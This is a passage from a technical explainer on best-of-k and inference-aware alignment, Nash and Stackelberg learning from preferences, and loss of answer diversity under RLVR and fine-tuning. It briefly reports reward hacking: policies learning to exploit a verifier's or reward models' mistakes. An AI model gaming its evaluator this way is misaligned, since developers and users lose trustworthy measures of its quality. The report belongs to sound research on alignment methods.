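Before InfAlign, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) tried the same general idea on maths and code in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. In their main method, the policy writes several answers, a learned verifier picks one, and the policy gets a reward only if that answer is correct. The policy can then learn both to produce correct answers and to avoid wrong ones that the verifier tends to favor.

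Training Gemma 2B with groups of 32 answers raised its accuracy on the MATH problems from 26.8% to 30.8% when a verifier picked from 32 answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, probably because the policy learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

Other versions of the method used the true reward to choose the answer, so they trained for pass@k. They raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0% and pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered both, with HumanEval falling to 59.8%. The versions that used the true reward gained much less when the learned verifier picked the answer, and the version trained with the verifier hardly raised pass@k. A model trained for one selector may therefore gain little with another.

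Balashankar and colleagues object that Chow and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, which makes the optimal solution degenerate, in that the same policy is best for every k. The gains must then come from something else, such as the model's uncertainty about which answer is right or the way training reaches its result.

The model trained with the verifier on groups of 32 also improved with a single draw, from 22% to 26%. Chow and colleagues suggest that larger groups let the model explore more kinds of answers and find better ones. This result is consistent with the trade-off in the table above, which compares the best possible policies. A model that is still far from the best policy for one answer can improve at both k = 1 and k = 32.

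### Newer tests, and users who want different things

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) builds the selection step into GRPO by multiplying each answer's update by k × r^(k-1), where r is the share of answers in the group that score lower. In a group of eight with k = 4, the best answer gets a weight of 2.7, an answer with four below it gets 0.5, and the worst gets zero. The weight has the same form as the best-of-k distribution above, and it requires no extra samples.

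Tests of this version used ProtGPT2, a language model that writes protein sequences. In the first task, the reward had an easily found peak and a higher, narrower one, with a heavily penalised region between them. In the second, the model had to write a protein whose tendency to repel water was the reverse of a given protein's. The table shows the expected reward of the best sequence.

| Task | Training | One draw | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
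|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | Standard | 3.18 | 5.30 | 10.06 |
| Two peaks | For best-of-4 | 9.73 | 11.92 | 12.16 |
| Reverse property | Standard | 7.26 | 8.02 | 8.89 |
| Reverse property | For best-of-4 | 5.82 | 9.05 | 9.94 |

In the second task, training for best-of-4 lowered the reward for one draw and raised it for four or more, as expected. In the first task, standard training got stuck at the lower peak, so training for best-of-4 was better even for one draw. These rewards are exact formulas, so the results may not carry over to reward models that only approximate human judgement.

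A reward model also ranks answers in a single order, which may not suit every user. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, consider users who want different things from the same model. They point out that InfAlign's method can't handle this case because it relies on a single scale of ranks. With two rewards, each answer has two ranks, and the relationship between them varies by prompt.

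In the paper's simplest example, each answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 - y^2, which is highest at 0, and another's is 1 - (1 - y)^2, which is highest at 1. A policy trained on the average of the two rewards always answers 0.5, which gives each user 0.75 however many answers they sample. If each user picks the better of two answers, the best policy spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. Each user then expects a reward of 0.83, although a single answer from this policy would give them only 0.67 on average. As k grows, the best policy puts more of its answers near 0 and 1. Spreading answers in this way is another form of hedging, here against uncertainty about which user will choose.

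Takakura and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained Mistral 7B with one reward for short answers and another for long ones. Standard GRPO produced answers of medium length that suited neither reward, while training for best-of-k produced a mixture of short and long answers. They then trained Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models based on Qwen3 4B. Their method gave better combinations of the two qualities than standard training when the best of four answers was chosen, but no improvement with one answer. As in the InfAlign experiments, a larger model judged the answers, so the experiments did not test whether human users would notice the gain.

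## In preference games, why can the optimal policy gain nothing from more answers?

A reward model ranks answers in a single order, but a group's majority preferences may not form one. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities, even though each user's ranking is consistent.

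*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training becomes a game between two policies that each give one answer, and a policy's payoff is its win rate against the other. The aim is to find the Nash policy, which has the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. Two copies of this policy form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

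The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other single-answer policy. A player who knew the opponent's policy could win half by copying it, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in such a game a player can guarantee half without knowing the opponent's policy. Nobody can guarantee more than half, because the opponent may be using the same policy.

In the cycle above, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the three groups instead make up 45%, 30% and 25% of users, the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. B gets only 10%, although 30% of users like it best, because the shares depend on the sizes of the majorities between pairs of answers. Munos and colleagues argue that such mixing reflects the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF, which would lead the policy to always give one answer.

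Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two answers tie, the Nash policy gives a single answer instead of a mix if and only if one answer beats every other by majority. The policy then gives that answer, called the Condorcet winner, even if the other answers form a cycle. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy gives only the fourth. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that voting theorists have studied the same solution since the 1960s under the name of maximal lotteries.

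### A majority of 51%

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and 51% of users prefer A while 49% prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives A. The table shows the share of users who find their favourite among k independent answers.

| k | Always A | A and B equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 75% |
| 4 | 51% | 94% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% |

The even mix hedges against uncertainty about which user is asking. It loses one percentage point at k = 1 and gains 24 at k = 2.

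The Nash objective rules out this exchange because it compares one answer from each side. Munos and colleagues count a tie between identical answers as half a win. Under that definition, a policy facing an opponent who always gives A wins 50% of the time when it gives A and 49% when it gives B. Any use of B therefore lowers the win rate below 50%, to 49.5% for the even mix, so only the policy that always gives A can guarantee 50%.

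*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses this construction to prove a general limit. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, a share 1/2 + ε of the population prefers one answer and the remaining 1/2 - ε prefers another. The Nash policy always gives the majority's answer, so all k samples are the same. An opponent who gives the other answer wins with the 1/2 - ε who prefer it, so the Nash policy can't guarantee a win rate above 1/2 + ε, however large k is.

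It is unclear how often real prompts have a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues study a model in which each judge's ranking is random but favors some answers over others. The chance that n answers include a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n with three judges, and almost as fast as 1/n with a large odd number of judges. They see this as good for minority preferences. But the result assumes that no answer's advantage over the others exceeds a limit that stays fixed as n grows.

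A policy that mixes answers can also fail a large minority of users. Suppose answer A comes in three wordings, and a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Suppose also that 51% of users prefer all three to B. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy mixes the three wordings evenly. It still never gives B, which loses to each of them, so 49% of users never see their favourite, however large k is.

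The KL penalty can prevent a full collapse. Halpern and colleagues note that Nash learning in practice applies it to both policies. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the penalised Nash policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.01/β), where β is the strength of the penalty and 0.01 is A's share minus one half. The policy then gives A 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.001. Most of the benefit of extra samples therefore remains under a strong penalty, but nearly all of it disappears as the penalty weakens.

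### What counts as winning with k answers

Cai and Zheng propose a goal that takes k into account. A policy that gives k answers has (k, f(k))-robust alignment if, on every prompt, its win rate is at least f(k) against any policy that gives one answer. The user picks a favourite from both policies' answers. If f(4) = 0.8, for example, at most 20% of users can prefer any given outside answer to all four of the policy's answers. The policy must therefore sometimes include any answer that is the favourite of more than 20% of users.

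For users with fixed rankings, Cai and Zheng count a tie as a win for the side with k answers. This makes sense because a user who finds the opponent's answer among the k has lost nothing. However, it changes the best policy even at k = 1. In the 51/49 example, always giving A now guarantees a win rate of only 51%, because the opponent can always give B. Giving A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time guarantees 75%, because many comparisons end in a tie.

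The proof of the limit on Nash learning therefore identifies the Nash policy correctly only if ties count as half a win, which conflicts with the paper's own definition for rankings. The conclusion still holds for Nash learning as Munos and colleagues define it. Under their definition, always giving A guarantees 50% or 51% at every k, depending on how the final comparison treats ties.

If every tie counted as half a win, no policy could guarantee a high win rate. In the example, an opponent that always gives A would at least tie for the 51% of users who prefer A. Even a policy that offered both answers every time would win only 0.49 + 0.51/2, or 74.5%.

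### Why k/(k+1) is the best possible rate

Cai and Zheng prove that the highest win rate a policy giving k answers can guarantee for every population is k/(k+1). This is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 91% for ten.

To see why no policy can do better in general, suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. If the policy gives four answers and the opponent gives a different one, each of the five is the favourite of 20% of users by symmetry, so the policy wins 80% of the time. If the opponent's answer is among the four, they tie. But the policy gives only four of the 1,000 answers at a time, so at least one answer appears in no more than 0.4% of its sets. An opponent who always gives that answer holds the policy to at most 80.08%. With more possible answers, this limit moves closer to 80%.

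To show that a policy can reach this rate, Cai and Zheng define a game with k + 1 players. Each player's policy gives one answer, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers their answer to each of the other k. The rules are the same for every player, so a standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, π*.

At this equilibrium, the k + 1 answers are independent draws from π*. As in the bound on best-of-k's win rate, each is equally likely to be the best, so each player wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time. By the definition of equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching to another policy. An answer from any other policy therefore beats k draws from π* at most 1/(k+1) of the time. The k draws win or tie the rest of the time, so their win rate is at least k/(k+1).

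With only two answers, we can find the equilibrium directly. Let q be the share of users who prefer A, and p the probability that each player gives A. A player who gives A wins if the user prefers A and all k other players give B, which has probability q(1 - p)^k. A player who gives B wins with probability (1 - q)p^k. At equilibrium these probabilities are equal, which is the condition for the best hedging policy with k + 1 answers rather than k. Players who give the same answer get nothing, which is also the payoff rule that led Collet and Korman's animals to spread out best.

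For the 51/49 population, the equilibrium policy gives A 51% of the time at k = 1 and 50.5% at k = 2. Cai and Zheng describe the game at k = 1 as identical to Nash learning, but this holds only if ties never occur. In their game a tie scores zero, while Nash learning counts it as half a win, so the Nash policy always gives A.

A policy can reach the k/(k+1) guarantee and still make poor use of its k answers. Suppose 80% of users prefer A. Always giving A meets the 80% guarantee for k = 4, even though all four answers are the same. The equilibrium policy gives A only 59% of the time, and 95% of users find their favourite among its four answers.

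### Different numbers of answers on each side

A developer may not know how many answers each user will sample. If a policy reaches the guarantee for k answers and someone draws l answers from it instead, Cai and Zheng prove that its win rate is at least

min(k, l)/(k+1).

A policy built for four answers therefore guarantees 20% with one draw, 40% with two, 60% with three, and 80% with four or more. The proof uses diminishing returns: l draws achieve at least l/k of what k draws achieve. Actual results can be much better. For the 51/49 population, one draw from the equilibrium policy for k = 4 gives users their favourite 50% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 20%.

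The opponent may also give several answers. Each of its l answers beats all k draws at most 1/(k+1) of the time, so the chance that at least one does is at most l/(k+1). The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least (k + 1 - l)/(k+1) of comparisons, which is 56% for eight answers against four. No policy can guarantee more than k/(k+l), or 67% here. The best possible guarantee lies between these two rates, and Cai and Zheng leave its exact value open. They prove that k/(k+l) is achievable if the opponent must draw its answers independently from one policy.

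Cai and Zheng's theorems also cover users whose choices are partly random, and for these users it matters how copies of the same answer are judged. Suppose users like A and B equally on average, and a policy offers two copies of A against one B. The user prefers A two thirds of the time if each copy is judged separately, with new random variation, but only half the time if both copies get the same judgement. With separate judgements, even a policy that always gives the same answer would benefit from more samples, which seems implausible because the texts are identical.

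### Committees that no candidate can beat

The same problem arises in elections. If no single candidate beats all the others, voters could elect a small committee instead. A committee is a Condorcet winning set if no majority of voters prefers the same outside candidate to every member. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, proved that a committee of six with this property exists however many voters and candidates there are. Nguyen, Song and Lin (2025), in *A few good choices*, reduced the number to five. Earlier work had shown that two members are not always enough.

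*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives a short proof based on drawing the committee at random from a carefully chosen lottery over candidates. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, each draw has a probability of at least 1 - t of being acceptable to a given voter. The probability that none of the k draws is acceptable to that voter is at most t^k, so some committee leaves at most that share of voters without an acceptable member. An outside candidate can win over those voters and, because of how the lottery was chosen, at most a further share 1 - t, for a total of at most 1 - t + t^k. With the best choice of t, this bound is 46.5% for five members, just below a majority. For four it is 52.8%, so the argument doesn't show that four are enough.

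For a policy that gives five answers, Cai and Zheng's bound is much lower, at 1/6 (16.7%). The bounds differ because the election result concerns a fixed committee. A challenger who knows its members can choose the candidate who appeals most to the voters the committee serves badly. An opponent doesn't have this advantage against a policy that draws new answers each time.

Earlier work on random committees implied that some distribution over sets of k answers reaches k/(k+1). Cai and Zheng show that independent draws from one ordinary policy can also reach this value, and they credit Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, with a similar result for rankings. Coordinating the answers therefore doesn't improve the guarantee that holds for every population, though it can still help in particular cases, such as the sorting example.

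Cai and Zheng ran no experiments with language models. They assume that the user, or a model acting for the user, picks the favourite from the k answers, though they acknowledge that people may not want to read many answers and that automatic selectors make mistakes. Training is another open problem. In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, and this has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in a game with more than two players. They do give a self-play algorithm that converges in theory for the game in which both sides draw independently from a policy.

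### A second policy that improves the first answer

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) test a different approach in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. In a Stackelberg game, the players move in turn. Here, a policy called the leader gives an answer, then a second policy, the follower, sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The leader's training rewards answers that are hard to improve on. In practice, one model plays both parts, acting as the follower when a prompt asks it to improve the previous answer.

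This works well in the three-way cycle. The follower chooses the answer that beats the last one, so it answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. A user whose favourite is A finds it within two answers 67% of the time and within three answers every time. With independent draws from the Nash policy, the figures are 56% and 70%.

It would not help with the 51/49 population, at least without a KL penalty. The leader would give A. The follower would then win 49% of comparisons by giving B and tie by repeating A, so its best response is to repeat A. The follower's training still depends on what the majority prefers, and a user who wants B would get A again on asking a second time.

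Pásztor and colleagues ran their experiments on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each attribute and treated the five models as separate annotators. They defined the preference for one answer over another as the share of the five that scored the first at least as high as the second. When they compared 20 answers to each test prompt, 57% of the prompts had at least one cycle.

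They then trained the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B separately with RLOO (an ordinary RLHF method), Nash learning and their own method. To measure the benefit of extra samples, they compared each trained model's best answer on one of the five attributes with the base model's best answer, giving both models the same number of attempts. The table shows the trained model's win rate, averaged over the attributes.

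| Training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (RLOO) | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| Nash learning | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Stackelberg learning | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

The RLHF model had collapsed to one stock reply, an apology for not discussing politics, so extra samples helped only the base model. The Nash model's lead barely changed, so it gained about as much from extra samples as the base model did. It had therefore not collapsed, even though Pásztor and colleagues used a KL penalty of only 0.001, at which a 51% majority would in theory remove nearly all variety. The Stackelberg model increased its lead at k = 2 but not after that. Between one and five samples, its win rate rose from 67% to 80% on correctness but fell from 71% to 59% on complexity.

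Training a model specifically to improve answers seems to matter. When Pásztor and colleagues asked the Nash model to improve its own answers, the new answers beat the originals 49% of the time. The Stackelberg follower's answers beat the Nash model's 60% of the time and its own leader's 61% of the time. However, the same five reward models guided training and judged these comparisons. On held-out data, they matched the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of the gain may come from exploiting their mistakes.

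The advantage over Nash learning also disappeared in larger models. The follower's answer beat the Nash model's in 51% of comparisons with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49% with Qwen2.5-3B, even though the follower's answer takes two generations and the Nash model's takes one. The leader's first answers won 38% and 36% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues had limited computing power and report that the 3B leader was still improving when training ended.

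A separate test used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project, with a larger language model as the judge during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% before training to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a reply follows exact instructions, the leader scored 72% and the follower 62%, compared with 67% before training.

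## Why does reinforcement learning concentrate a model on few answers?

A Nash policy can settle on one answer because a slim majority of users prefers it. RLVR gives every correct answer the same reward of 1, so it has no such preference among them. An answer here is the whole text that the model writes, so even a maths problem with a single solution has many correct answers, which can reach that solution by different methods. Yet models trained with RLVR often use fewer of these methods as training goes on.

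A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't by itself require a model to concentrate on few answers. If a prompt has two correct answers, a policy that always gives the first has an expected reward of 1, but so does a policy that always gives the second, and so does any mixture of the two. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such a reward has infinitely many optimal policies whenever a prompt has at least two correct answers. Which of them a model approaches depends on the path training takes and on any term added to the reward, such as a KL penalty.

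### Why the likelier answer pulls ahead

Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of the expected reward. To see where it leads, give each answer i a score z_i and let its probability p_i be e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all answers. This is called a softmax policy. Let r_i be the reward for answer i and J the expected reward. A small increase in z_i changes J at the rate

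p_i(r_i - J),

so exact gradient ascent changes z_i at that rate. The logarithm of p_1/p_2 is z_1 - z_2. For two correct answers, both with a reward of 1, it therefore changes at the rate

p_1(1 - J) - p_2(1 - J) = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - J).

If the first answer is already more likely, the gap widens until every answer is correct, even though the two answers are equally good. This happens because of the factor p_i. The model samples a more likely answer more often, and training strengthens it each time. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general form of this result for any rewards.

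The table follows the example from the start of this section under exact gradient ascent.

| Chance of a correct answer | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14.2 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 42.8 |

At first, both correct answers gain probability from the wrong one. Once the wrong answer has little probability left, the first correct answer gains mainly from the second.

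Sinha and colleagues describe the ratio as growing exponentially, but in this example the growth slows because 1 - J shrinks as the policy improves. Reaching 99.9% takes about fifty times as long as reaching 90%. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. With large groups, this changes only how fast training moves along this path. The calculation is an idealisation because it gives each text a separate score, whereas a real model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, one token at a time.

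### The effect of sampling a few answers

If two correct answers are exactly equally likely, the formula gives a rate of zero and exact gradient ascent keeps them equal. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so chance makes one more likely than the other. Dang, Baek and colleagues study a policy with several equally good answers and one bad one in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) and the longer *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, the policy eventually gives a single good answer every time. This holds for GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. Whichever good answer comes up more often early on becomes more likely, and the reward does not push the policy back towards an even split.

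The theorem describes unlimited training and gives no estimate of how long the collapse takes. In GRPO, the collapse should slow as the model improves, because a group of answers produces no update when all of them are correct.

Small groups especially disadvantage rare methods. A correct method that the model uses 1% of the time appears in only 8% of groups of eight, compared with 47% of groups of 64. When it is missing and another correct method is present, GRPO raises the other method's score and leaves the missing one's unchanged. GRPO raises the rare method's score a lot when it does appear, but its probability may have fallen considerably by then.

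Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. They sampled eight answers per problem and used no KL penalty. The share of training spent on problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This resembles the lower rows of the table, where the policy gains little accuracy and loses much of its variety.

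Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that most reinforcement learning updates can't improve pass@256. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the natural estimate of p, the probability that a single answer is correct, is 1/8. That already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so further training on the problem can only concentrate the policy. This argument is somewhat too strong, because one success in eight may be luck. A problem with p = 0.005 produces at least one success in 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

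### What a KL penalty preserves

As in ordinary RLHF, the best policy under a KL penalty weights each reference probability by e^(R/β), so the ratio between two answers is

π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2) × e^((R(y_1) - R(y_2))/β).

For two correct answers the last factor is 1, so at any β the best policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, as in the solution of Matrenok and colleagues. In the example, β = 0.33 gives a policy that is correct 90% of the time, with probabilities of 60% and 30% for the two correct answers and 10% for the wrong one. Gradient ascent without a penalty reaches the same accuracy, but gives the two correct answers 75% and 15%.

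As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Here it would give the two correct answers 67% and 33% of the time. In theory, even a tiny penalty picks out one varied policy from the infinitely many that maximise the reward.

With graded rewards, a small penalty has the opposite effect. Suppose a reward model scores one summary 0.9 and another 0.8, and the reference policy writes both equally often. At β = 0.01, the best policy writes the first about 22,000 (e^10) times as often as the second. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value the factor is about 10^43. So an RLHF policy that writes only one of two nearly equal summaries may have optimised its objective correctly.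 The same concentration would occur in RLVR if a developer added a 0.1 bonus for neat formatting.

The two answers are equally likely only if the difference in reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small example with one answer that had a reward of 0.75 and another that had a reward of 1 but was about seven times rarer under the reference policy. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.13, and the preferred answer did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

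The paper's title fits graded rewards better than right-or-wrong ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a policy that inherits a hundred-to-one ratio between two high-reward answers has collapsed. But the penalised objective did not create that imbalance and would not increase it.

### Why training may miss the penalised optimum

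Many RLVR runs use no KL penalty, and those that do usually implement it in a way that doesn't optimise the objective above. GRPO estimates the penalty from sampled tokens and takes the gradient of that estimate. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the estimate is correct on average but its gradient is not. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths, using the correct gradient gave better accuracy. They did not test whether it also kept the answers more varied.

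The model may also be unable to represent the filtered model. To do so, it would have to remove every wrong answer while keeping the correct ones in their original proportions, which is much harder than memorising one correct text. If it can't do both, a weak penalty favors accuracy over variety. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a prompt with three correct answers. The first is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions, while the second is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. In this example, the second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

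Dymetman also trained a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't use the first token directly. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the sequences 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

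A model of this kind can use at most three sequences if it is always correct, which explains the fall from nine sequences to three but not the fall from three to one. Keeping 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would be just as accurate and closer to the reference policy, so it would score higher on the penalised objective. Gradient ascent did not find this policy. Dymetman reports a similar collapse under a weak penalty in a model that can represent the filtered model exactly. The path of training can therefore affect the result even when a KL penalty makes the optimum unique.

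### Falling entropy in trained models

Researchers often measure variety by entropy, the average of -log p over the policy's answers, where p is the probability the policy gives each answer. Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same answer, and log m if it gives m answers equally often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Among the correct answers in the example, entropy falls from 0.64 nats at the start to 0.11 when the policy is 99.9% accurate.

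Part of any measured fall in variety may be harmless, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoid this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. A program can list every solution, so they could measure variety among correct answers alone. They studied two training runs on models with 3 billion parameters. They start the comparison from early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) because the untrained model in the PPO run rarely followed the required format.

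| Run and training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the GRPO run, the entropy of the opening move (the first number and operation) among correct solutions fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats, roughly equivalent to going from five equally common openings to two. The PPO model lost variety even on problems it still solved. On 58 problems that it solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%.

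Most of the change was in how solutions began. Zhou and Li measured the probability that the models assigned to a fixed set of correct solutions, and found that it fell 11 to 16 times more per token in the opening than in the rest. The late PPO model completed a solution with a particular opening 1.8% of the time when it had to choose the opening itself, and 21.2% of the time when they supplied it. The early model did so only 11.3% of the time when given the opening. Training had made the model better at completing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

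Larger models show a similar but less uniform pattern. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer for Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR, on six maths benchmarks. Entropy fell by 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Pass@64 hardly changed, going from 75.4% to 76.0% in the smaller model and staying at 77.4% in the larger.

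Another 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, lost little variety. Its developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then on preferences, and finally with RLVR. Across the three stages, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while entropy rose from 1.189 to 1.269 nats and then fell to 1.137. So training doesn't always cause a large loss of variety. But OLMo-3 differs from the Qwen models in its data and architecture as well as its training stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

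### When a lost method matters

A model that loses one method can still solve a prompt if another method works there. One problem in the benchmarks asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's total. Before RLVR, the smaller Qwen model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts, and usually set up an equation instead. Both versions found the right answer within 64 attempts, so pass@64 was unaffected.

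This concentration lowers pass@k on prompts where only the rarely used method works. Suppose a model trains on problems that two methods both solve, and ends up using the second method only 2.3% of the time, as in the last row of the first table. If it uses the methods in the same proportions on a new problem that only the second method can solve, its pass@10 on that problem is 21%. It would be 98% if training had kept the original ratio of two to one. The loss would not show up on the training problems, because the model solves nearly all of them with either ratio.

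This example assumes that a habit learned on one set of problems carries over to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that a loss of variety on solved problems does spread to unsolved ones. In the Countdown experiments, some losses were also hard to reverse with more attempts. Zhou and Li found 33 problems that the PPO model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts each.

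### Narrowing before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers and usually comes before reinforcement learning, also narrows a model. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that pass@256 fell during this stage. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They sampled 100 answers per test problem from each checkpoint saved along the way. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. Later checkpoints gave fewer distinct final answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems and used fewer distinct sequences of calculations.

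The table compares the Qwen model's best result at any checkpoint with its result at the last checkpoint. "Distinct answers" means trying the model's k most probable final answers once each.

| Checkpoint and method | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, independent samples | 56.5% | 66.6% | 76.0% |
| Last, independent samples | 54.7% | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Best, distinct answers | 76.0% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
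| Last, distinct answers | 73.0% | 81.4% | 87.8% |

With independent samples, the success rate falls only about two points from the best checkpoint to the last. Even this small difference is uncertain, because the paper prints some of the best-checkpoint figures under Gemma's name. Duplicate answers lower the success rate far more. At k = 4, trying distinct answers would raise the last checkpoint's success rate by almost 17 points, although finding the most probable answers takes many more than k samples.

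Dang and colleagues explain the fall in pass@k with an upper bound. Average pass@k is at most

1 - ((1 - m)^2 + v)^(k/2),

where m is the average of p over the test problems and v is its variance. Fine-tuning raised m, which raises the bound, but it also raised v, which lowers it. Increasingly, the model solved a problem almost every time or almost never, like model A in the first section. At k = 2 the bound is exact, and it gives model A's 0.5 and model B's 0.75.

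When Dang and colleagues continued training the fine-tuned checkpoints with reinforcement learning, pass@1 improved but pass@k did not recover. A KL penalty probably wouldn't help, because it preserves the ratios between the starting policy's probabilities for correct answers, including any imbalance that fine-tuning created.

The effect was weaker in a larger model with broader training data. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked answers in maths, science and coding, then tested it on 30 competition problems. Its pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly after the third epoch but didn't fall. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared several models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent drop in pass@k at k = 5 or k = 10. Pass@k usually rose with pass@1, and where it fell, pass@1 tended to fall too. At such small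 k, a gain in accuracy can easily outweigh a loss of variety, so this result doesn't rule out a decline at k = 256.

The training data also affect how much variety supervised fine-tuning removes. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown with different numbers of example solutions per problem. With one example each, the model found 47% of all solutions to new problems, and with eight it found 77%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models, Think and Instruct, trained in the same three stages on different data. They lost variety at different stages but ended at similar levels on most tasks. They lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

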